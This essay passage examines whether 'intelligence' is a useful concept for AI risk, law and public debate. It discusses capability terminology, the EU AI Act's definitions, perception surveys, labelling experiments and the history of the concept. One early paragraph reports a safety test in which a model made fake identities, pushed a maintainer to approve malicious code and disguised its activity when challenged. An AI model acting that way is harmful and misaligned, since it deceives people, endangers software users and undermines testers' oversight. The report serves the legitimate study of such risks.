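With this change, the basic argument for catastrophic risk is that developers are on course to build systems with very general capabilities, and that such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower people. We can examine both claims without deciding whether a machine understands anything.

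Fourie describes an incident that shows how well this can work. During cyber-security testing by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, created several fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Testers can report what the model did, and the developer can respond, even if they disagree about whether the model knew what a lie was.

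Supporters of this proposal would keep "intelligence" for research into whether a system really understands the world, and avoid it only when discussing risk. Even there, "capabilities" has the disadvantage of sounding like a list of optional features, so a listener may ask why developers don't leave out the dangerous ones, such as deception.

The usual answer is that abilities tend to develop together. A program that learns to play chess well may also learn to set traps, though nobody meant to teach it to mislead. But "intelligence" already suggests that abilities go together, while "capabilities" hides this connection. The term "general capability" solves the problem but brings back much of the old concept. Supporters of replacing "intelligence" even cite Legg and Hutter's definition of it as an example of what they mean by general capability.

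"Capability" is also very broad, since it includes the strength of a robot's arm. "Cognitive ability" would exclude that, but it reintroduces the idea of a mind. Another suggestion is to use several phrases in turn, so that people who dislike one will still notice the idea behind it. This is sensible in conversation but not in a safety standard, where readers would wonder whether each phrase meant something different.

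Claims about capability are at least easier to test, if testers state the conditions. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, so a company that tried only the standard software would have greatly underestimated the model. A system may therefore be able to do much more than a low score on one test suggests.

### "Intelligence" as shorthand

Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother means that he could lift more, grip harder, beat her at wrestling, and so on. We say "stronger" because nobody has time to list all these claims, and they will probably all turn out true or false together.

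Alexander thinks "intelligence" works in the same way. Einstein was better than a toddler at arithmetic, riddles, reading and building things. People's verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, nearly as high as the 0.76 correlation between grip strength in their left and right hands.

The analogy also shows where the concept stops being useful. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing but lose to him at weightlifting, and then there may be no answer to which of them is stronger. Likewise, Alexander sees no objective answer to whether Einstein or Beethoven was smarter. If arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip or to winning fights, we would have good reason to give up the concept of strength.

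The concept of intelligence is useful for predicting how language models will compare with each other, because their benchmark scores tend to rise together. It is less useful for comparing a model with a person, because their strengths can be so different. In that case, calling one "more intelligent" is a poor guide to what it will do, and a list of capabilities is safer.

Alexander also argues that the concept has been fruitful. In the 2000s and 2010s, many researchers mocked the idea of general intelligence and expected progress to come from expert knowledge of language, vision or the body. OpenAI instead trained large, fairly general networks on more and more data, and this worked better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had called this pattern "the bitter lesson", because more computing power and data kept producing better results than clever hand-built methods.

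The history supports expecting abilities to improve together. It is weaker evidence for keeping the word "intelligence", because a company that spoke only of general capability could have made the same bet. But it counts against replacing the word with a long list of separate skills, since the list alone would give no reason to expect a model that got better at translation to also get better at programming.

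"Intelligence" can summarise what we expect of a system before anyone has tested it on a particular task, but a hospital or an airline that is about to rely on the system needs to know its tested capabilities. We already describe strength in both general and specific terms. People call a crane strong, but a builder who needs to lift a steel beam reads the crane's load plate, which gives the weight it can lift at a certain reach.

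### A legal definition that doesn't depend on intelligence

A law on AI has to say which software it covers, and companies must be able to apply the definition without first settling what intelligence is. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that:

- operates with some degree of autonomy;
- may adapt after people start using it;
- pursues explicit or implicit objectives;
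- infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
- can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs.

The Act's wording closely follows the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in 2023. The 2019 version referred to human-defined objectives. The revised version allows implicit objectives, so it can cover a system that learned an unstated goal from its training data. Both definitions resemble Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but they add objectives and don't require a system to adapt.

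Most of the conditions exclude very little. A washing machine works without supervision, has an objective and affects its surroundings. The definition therefore relies on inference to separate AI from ordinary software. The Act's preamble says that the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people to carry out operations automatically. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines explaining which systems the definition covers.

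The guidelines give some examples that are hard to reconcile. They exclude a chess program that searches ahead and judges positions by a formula its programmers wrote, but they include early medical expert systems, which used rules encoded from doctors' knowledge to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Both kinds of program apply human knowledge to cases nobody had considered in advance. On this reading, a program much like Deep Blue might not be an AI system in law, although people have used Deep Blue as an example of AI for decades. AlphaGo would count because it learned from data.

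Simple statistical methods cause a more practical problem. The guidelines list linear and logistic regression among the methods that can fall outside the definition, because they infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing". Yet the guidelines also treat learning from labelled examples as a standard form of inference, which is how a bank fits a logistic regression to its records of past borrowers. Such a model is mathematically the same as a neural network with a single unit. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so an applicant's legal protection could depend on whether the bank's model had one unit or several hundred, even if both models rejected the same people.

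These difficulties don't show that the Act should have used "intelligence", since a court would find it even harder to decide whether a credit-scoring program understands debt. But avoiding the word has not removed the vagueness, which now comes mostly from "infers".

The Act relies on capability for the most powerful models. It defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the technology improves, so a model that meets it one year may no longer meet it two years later.

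Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is much more precise than the concept of capability, but it measures training computation rather than capability itself. A developer who found a way to train an equally capable model with less computation could stay below the threshold, and the Commission would then have to designate the model individually after assessing its capabilities.

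## How people use the word and whether its use can be changed

The European Union can define "AI system" for one law, but it has no such control over what people mean by "intelligent" in conversation. Anyone who wants to narrow, extend or replace the concept has to account for how people already use the word and may continue to use it.

### What people mean when they call someone smart

Psychologists have found some notion of intelligence in every culture they have studied. People mostly use it to compare one person with another, and they don't need a theory of how the brain works to do so. If you call a colleague smart, you mean roughly that she solves certain problems better than most people, and you expect her to do well at similar ones.

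Cultures differ over which problems a person must handle well to be called intelligent. The Chewa people of Zambia associate intelligence with cooperation and obedience. The Luo people of Kenya have separate terms for intelligence based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. In Usenge, a Kenyan village where more than 95% of children have parasitic illnesses, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well children could use herbal medicines. Children who did well tended to do worse on a test of English vocabulary, and scores on the medicine test did not correlate with scores on a test of abstract reasoning. Many families there put little value on formal schooling. A child's uncle might therefore call her bright when an American teacher would call her slow, and both could be right because they have different problems in mind.

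People who argue about machines may differ in the same way. Someone who thinks of theorems as the hardest problems will be more willing to call a theorem-proving program intelligent than someone who thinks first of calming a frightened child.

The ordinary concept of intelligence also developed for comparing people, who all have much the same kind of brain. Speakers rarely had to decide whether intelligence depends on results or on the process that produces them, because similar results usually came from similar processes. Ordinary usage is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine that works by an unfamiliar process should count as intelligent.

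### Whether people call artificial systems intelligent

In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 63.5% of participants agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence. When YouGov asked 1,110 American adults in July 2026 whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The margin of error was about four points, so the difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. More people favoured AI than humans for questions that need factual knowledge (44% to 18%), but more favoured humans for questions that need creativity (37% to 25%).

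YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI with particular people, and 52% said AI is better at thinking than Donald Trump, while 51% said the same about Joe Biden. The answers seem to reflect politics as much as views of AI. Democrats were much more likely to rate AI above Republicans than above members of their own party, and Republicans did the reverse. Comparing someone's thinking with a machine's is partly a way to praise or insult them, and a more exact definition of intelligence won't stop people doing that.

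In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on agency (the mental capacity to think and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). They rated the AI systems low to moderate on agency and very low on experience. Many people, then, already treat thinking and feeling as separate questions.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 and found them more sceptical. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. Students were the most likely to agree, at about 56%, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. Respondents who aimed to build intelligent technology were also more likely to say that it already existed.

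The surveys used different questions at different times, so we can't conclude that the public is more willing than researchers to call artificial systems intelligent. People may also attribute "social intelligence" more readily than "intelligence" without an adjective.

Højer and colleagues also asked respondents what something needs to count as intelligent. About 86% chose generalisation, and about 83% chose each of adaptability and reasoning. For each of these criteria, between 54% and 59% said that systems at the time lacked it. Since then, agents have worked out unfamiliar environments without instructions, and language models have produced proofs that computers can check. If researchers meant what they said about these criteria, a new survey should find many more of them willing to call such systems intelligent. If it didn't, they were probably relying on some further condition.

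In the survey by Højer and colleagues, more respondents called ants intelligent than language models, which ranked between ants and amoebas. The survey defined reasoning as logical inference, and it is hard to see how an ant could beat a language model at that. Respondents may have given ants credit for being alive, or compared ants with other insects and language models with people. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use the word "intelligence" differently for different entities.

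### Does the label change what people think?

If the word "intelligence" misleads people about AI, describing a system in other terms should change what they think of it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer et al., 2021) tested this before ChatGPT, comparing ten labels for systems that make or support decisions in two studies with 397 and 622 participants. The label accounted for 11% to 44% of the variation in the properties people ascribed to a system, such as its complexity. It had some effect on how much they trusted the system and how fair they thought it was, but none on how well they expected it to do particular tasks.

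Later experiments that changed whole descriptions found smaller effects. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented products, written with or without language that made the products seem human. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms, and the kind of product affected trust more than the wording did.

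Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American participants seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. One version called recommendation systems "smart engines" and the other "complex sets of algorithms". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work and whether it is good for society. The researchers analysed 815 responses, excluding people who failed a reading test.

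The human-like wording had little or no effect on any of these opinions. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their opinions changed substantially, so the experiment could detect a change. A text's claims about AI seem to affect opinions much more than its use of words like "thinks".

But this experiment did not test the word "intelligence" by itself. For example, both versions of one passage about language models refer to "today's AI boom". Hou and colleagues also measured opinions right after a single reading, and they leave open whether years of exposure would have a larger effect.

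In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Telling some of them that it was an AI changed none of their measured opinions of it by more than 0.08 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a random person from the higher-scoring group would rate the chatbot higher than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. A label warning that the chatbot was sycophantic reduced moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 55%. The more specific label had a larger effect, probably because it told people something they didn't know.

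That may also explain why labels on articles have a clearer effect. Such labels give readers new information about where an article came from. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with 3,861 British adults, found that people thought an article less accurate when it was labeled as written by AI. We would expect the opposite if the word "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" worked as a compliment.

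Perhaps few people still hear the "intelligence" in "AI" as a compliment. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The most common answer was chatbots, given by 29%, while 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. People may now use "AI" mainly as a name for a group of products, without implying that the products are intelligent, just as they say "guinea pig" without implying that the animal is a pig.

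Højer and colleagues, by contrast, write that using the term "AI" implies that "intelligence" applies, although most of their respondents deny that it does. But their own results count against this. About 73% of the respondents whose main field was AI did not agree that current systems were intelligent, even though they presumably use the term every day.

### A concept with a bad history

Some people object to "intelligence" because the concept has harmed people. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, calls it value-laden, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and argues that powerful groups have long used it to justify their power. Aristotle held that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. European colonists claimed that the peoples they conquered were mentally unfit to govern themselves. Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", thought that poor people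 were poor because they had inherited less ability.

The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way to rank everyone. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to argue that some races were more intelligent than others. Brigham later admitted that this analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about much stricter immigration laws.

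Cave suggests that this history may affect how people think about AI in several ways. When prominent scientists write that everything civilisation offers comes from intelligence, they overlook qualities such as kindness and hard work. Academic fields that value "brilliance" most have fewer women and African Americans, and excitement about intelligent machines could make this worse. People may worry more about lawyers losing their jobs than about the poorer people whom automated systems are more likely to harm. Those who believe that the most intelligent should rule have a particular reason to fear a machine more intelligent than they are.

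The finding about brilliance is the best supported of these, but it concerns what people believe about human talent. Cave offers the link with AI as a hypothesis, and the labelling experiments give little reason to expect that renaming the technology would change who gets hired. The point about fear may explain why some people worry about superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether their worry is justified.

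A concept with a bad history can still be useful. Binet's test helped identify children who needed more teaching, and Brigham used tests descended from it to defend racism. Even critics of such tests need the concept, because arguing that a test measures familiarity with English rather than intelligence requires distinguishing the two. Cave does not reject the whole science of mental testing, and calls the idea of abandoning the word "quixotic".

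A new word could also acquire the old prejudices. In 1910 the American psychologist Henry Goddard coined "moron" as a technical term for adults whose test results matched those of children aged 8 to 12. It soon became an insult, because people's contempt for those it described had not changed. Companies and governments that want to rank people by worth can use "cognitive capability" as easily as "intelligence". This history is a better argument against ranking everyone on a single scale than against using any particular word.

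### In the eye of the beholder

While Cave asks what people have used the concept for, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam ask why we have it in *What is intelligent life?*. They argue that intelligence is a human way of noticing traits that helped our ancestors survive, rather than a single thing in nature. An early human who saw a neighbour outwit a leopard had good reason to pay attention to them. On their account, we therefore evolved to notice when someone solves a problem in a way we didn't expect, and we call what we notice "intelligence".

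Desmond and Haslam use this to explain why the criteria for machine intelligence keep moving. Once we can predict that a program will win at chess, it no longer surprises us, so we stop calling it intelligent. We judge animals the same way. A California ground squirrel looks clever when it chews shed rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur, which hides its scent. It looks stupid when it freezes in front of a car, although freezing is also a fixed response that usually protects it from predators.

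Surprise can't be the whole explanation. A lottery winner succeeds in a very surprising way, but we don't call the winner intelligent. A doctor who has made excellent diagnoses for thirty years surprises nobody, and we still do. YouGov's results don't fit well either. Americans who use AI a lot are more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that it beats people at each of the three kinds of question in the poll. If familiarity wore away the impression of intelligence, we would expect the opposite. (People who already admire AI may also use it more, so this is only weak evidence.)

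Even if our interest in intelligence comes from our evolutionary history, what we notice can be real, as when a neighbour escapes a leopard. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, so the word "poisonous" makes sense only relative to some animal. But once we specify the animal, whether something is poisonous doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, who is asking may affect which problems matter, but it doesn't affect how well a system solves them.

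Desmond and Haslam conclude that the search for artificial general intelligence "misses the point", because intelligence makes sense only in relation to people. This doesn't follow if the goal is a system that can do the work people do, since that goal requires a human standard. Their argument is stronger against carelessly inferring one ability from another. In people, skilful tool use goes with counting and planning because children develop these abilities together, but a sea otter that uses tools may be unable to count or plan. Similarly, a chatbot that speaks fluently may lack other abilities that accompany fluent speech in people.

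### Who controls what a word means?

The philosopher Herman Cappelen doubts that someone who found a better concept of intelligence could make the word express it. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he starts from the view that a word's meaning depends largely on facts outside any speaker's head, such as how people first used it, how they passed it on and what experts do with it. Nobody knows all these facts or exactly how they combine to fix its meaning, and nobody controls them. Cappelen concludes that changes in meaning are mostly beyond our control, though he thinks we should keep trying to improve our concepts.

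The name "Madagascar" shows how this can happen. It once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, without intending to change its meaning. Others followed him, and it now refers to the island.

The history of "artificial intelligence" partly supports Cappelen. McCarthy and his colleagues succeeded in naming a field, even though Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who also attended the Dartmouth meeting, preferred "complex information processing". But McCarthy could not control how others later used the name. Correia (2026) observes in *Rethinking intelligence* that companies now put "AI-powered" on everything from spam filters to photo editors.

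Deliberate changes to how a word is used sometimes succeed. Astronomers persuaded most textbook publishers to stop counting Pluto as a planet, because publishers already treated them as the authority on planets. No group has that authority over "intelligence". Psychologists, computer scientists, teachers and advertisers all use the word, and none has to accept a ruling from the others. In the 1970s American activists spread the term "sexual harassment", which gave people a name for something they had experienced and found hard to describe. Courts and employers then adopted it. A new name for AI, by contrast, would have to displace one that nearly everyone already knows.

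Cappelen's doubt applies mainly to the meaning of words in a shared language. Writers have much more control over what they mean by a word on a particular occasion, as long as they tell their readers. So the chances of reform depend largely on how many people have to cooperate.

### Practical options

Of the three options, replacing the word needs the most cooperation. Correia thinks "artificial intelligence" misleads students and teachers, and suggests replacing it with "collective memory interface", "cognitive amplifier", "knowledge assistant" or "thinking support tool", while admitting that none is perfect. Each term implies a theory of what AI does, which may be wrong. "Collective memory interface" suits a chatbot that explains the French Revolution, but not a spam filter or a program that finds a new proof. "Knowledge assistant" may not reduce misplaced trust. *From tools to thieves*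 (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that those who thought of it as an assistant or a friend tended to trust it more.

Keeping the old word and adding an adjective is easier. "Artificial" was meant to be such an adjective, but it is ambiguous. It can describe a real thing that people make, like artificial light, or an imitation, like artificial flowers, so people who disagree about whether machines are really intelligent can all accept the phrase "artificial intelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term, "strange intelligence", is more informative because it suggests a mix of strengths and weaknesses unlike a human's. It also discourages people from ranking every mind on a single scale of intelligence. A graph of an "intelligence explosion" needs such a scale for its vertical axis, and someone who has just read that the intelligence is strange may ask what the axis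 measures.

Some writers put "intelligence" in quotation marks instead, a habit that an essay from the Long Now Foundation associates with intellectuals who consider AI fake. Readers can tell from the quotation marks that the writer has doubts, but not whether the system is supposed to lack understanding, life or general ability. An adjective gives them at least some information, although headline writers will often leave it out.

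Numbered senses, like Chalmers's intelligence-1 and intelligence-2, are more exact. Millions of people talk about type 1 and type 2 diabetes without difficulty, so numbered senses may work in public use even if they sound academic. The diabetes numbers caught on because the two diseases need different treatment. Numbered senses of intelligence would probably need a similar practical difference. For example, a hospital might require human supervision for systems that have only intelligence-1. Descriptive names would be easier to remember than numbers, and the four Luo terms show that ordinary language can divide intelligence in this way.

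A definition for one document needs only its readers' cooperation. A company can state in its safety report that "intelligence" means the ability to learn new tasks from a few examples, and then report how well its model did. This would improve on common practice, since Højer and colleagues note that most research papers on language models that use the term don't define it. But people quote sentences without the definitions they depend on. A journalist who reads that the model is "highly intelligent" may repeat only those words. The company can make this less likely by putting the definition into the claim itself, as in "The model learned nine of ten new games within twenty attempts." If that sentence tells readers everything they need, the company can leave out the word "intelligent".
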